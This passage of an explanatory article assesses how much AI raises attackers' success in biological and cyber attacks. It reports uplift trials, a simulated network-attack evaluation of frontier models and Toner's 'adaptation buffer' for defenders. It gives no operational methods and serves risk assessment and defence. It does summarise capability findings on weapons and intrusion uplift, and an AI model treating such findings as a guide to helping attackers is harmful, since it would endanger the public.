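Other measures look better for AI. AI users were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished that task about six days sooner. But people who used AI more didn't do better, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

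It's unclear whether the trial overstates or understates what an attacker could do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or hide from the police. But they could work only during four-hour sessions, and a determined attacker could take much longer than eight weeks.

The result also may not hold for newer models. In 2025 the models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and better models may make fewer mistakes. People will probably become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

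AI makes a much bigger difference when novices can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, although novices with and without AI did about equally well on a long-form virology test. More accurate answers don't always lead to a better plan. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), experts graded attack plans by people with only basic technical training. The study confirmed a material improvement from AI in plans for radiological weapons, but not in those for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

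These studies suggest that AI improves a novice's knowledge more than their ability to carry out an attack. For biological weapons, a large rise in A may therefore lead to a much smaller rise in successful attacks, at least until AI can also help with the physical work.

### Success in cyberattacks

A cyberattack needs no laboratory, and an AI agent can carry out many of the steps itself. In the simulated network attack described earlier, the best result rose within two months from no successes in ten attempts to six in ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate of the better model, Claude Mythos Preview, could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Even so, S on this test rose from close to zero to a substantial level.

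Anterola and colleagues caution that this test is only a proxy for success in real cybercrime. It gives every model the same way into the network to make them comparable, so it doesn't measure whether they could break in. A real attacker with two independent ways in, each with a 30% chance of working, would have a 51% chance of getting in.

Attackers can also repeat a cyberattack cheaply. If a model succeeds 20% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did on this test, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 89%. In the biology trial, by contrast, eight weeks of work rarely led to success. Real attempts on the same company wouldn't be fully independent, because the same defence might stop all of them and a failed attack could alert the security team.

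Intent is also much more common for cyberattacks than for biological attacks, because cybercrime is profitable. Most cybercriminals want money and have little reason to cause a catastrophe, but some could do so by accident or because a victim refuses to pay. Since intent is common and AI can do much of the work, the number of actors with access to a capable model is a better guide to the risk of cyberattacks than to the risk of biological ones.

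### The time to prepare

Defenders can reduce S before a capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest investors in compute, who usually reach a dangerous capability first, could use their stronger models to build defences against weaker ones.

In 2025 Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. Defenders can't use all of it, because somebody has to notice the capability first:

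usable time = capability lag − time to notice

If an open-weight model matches the frontier after six months and the leading developer takes two months to discover what its own model can do, defenders have four months left to prepare. If the lag shrinks by a third, to four months, their preparation time halves to two. If the developer never tests for the capability, the whole lag may pass before anyone starts preparing. Pilz and colleagues therefore want companies to test their models thoroughly and governments to set up ways of sharing the results.

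A few months is enough to fix many software flaws, but a fix protects only those who install it. A small company or hospital running old software may take longer than the buffer to do so. A buffer also helps more against attacks on known weaknesses than against fraud, because no software update can stop people from believing a convincing message.

Some biological defences are faster to put in place than vaccines and stockpiles. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and Righetti notes that his success rates could change if governments required better screening. Laboratory work also gives defenders time, because a novice who downloads a model still has months of work ahead, whereas somebody with a suitable cyber model could attack the same day.

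Defences can offset a rise in access or skill. If AI raised the newcomers' chance of success from 2% to 20% in the invented example at the start, their successful attacks would increase from 0.004 to 0.04 a year. A defence that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks would bring the figure back to 0.004, but only if it was in place before the newcomers gained access.

Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that even much stronger models can't provide an adequate defence. In that case a longer buffer would only delay the harm. They therefore want governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare to restrict their spread before anyone releases them.
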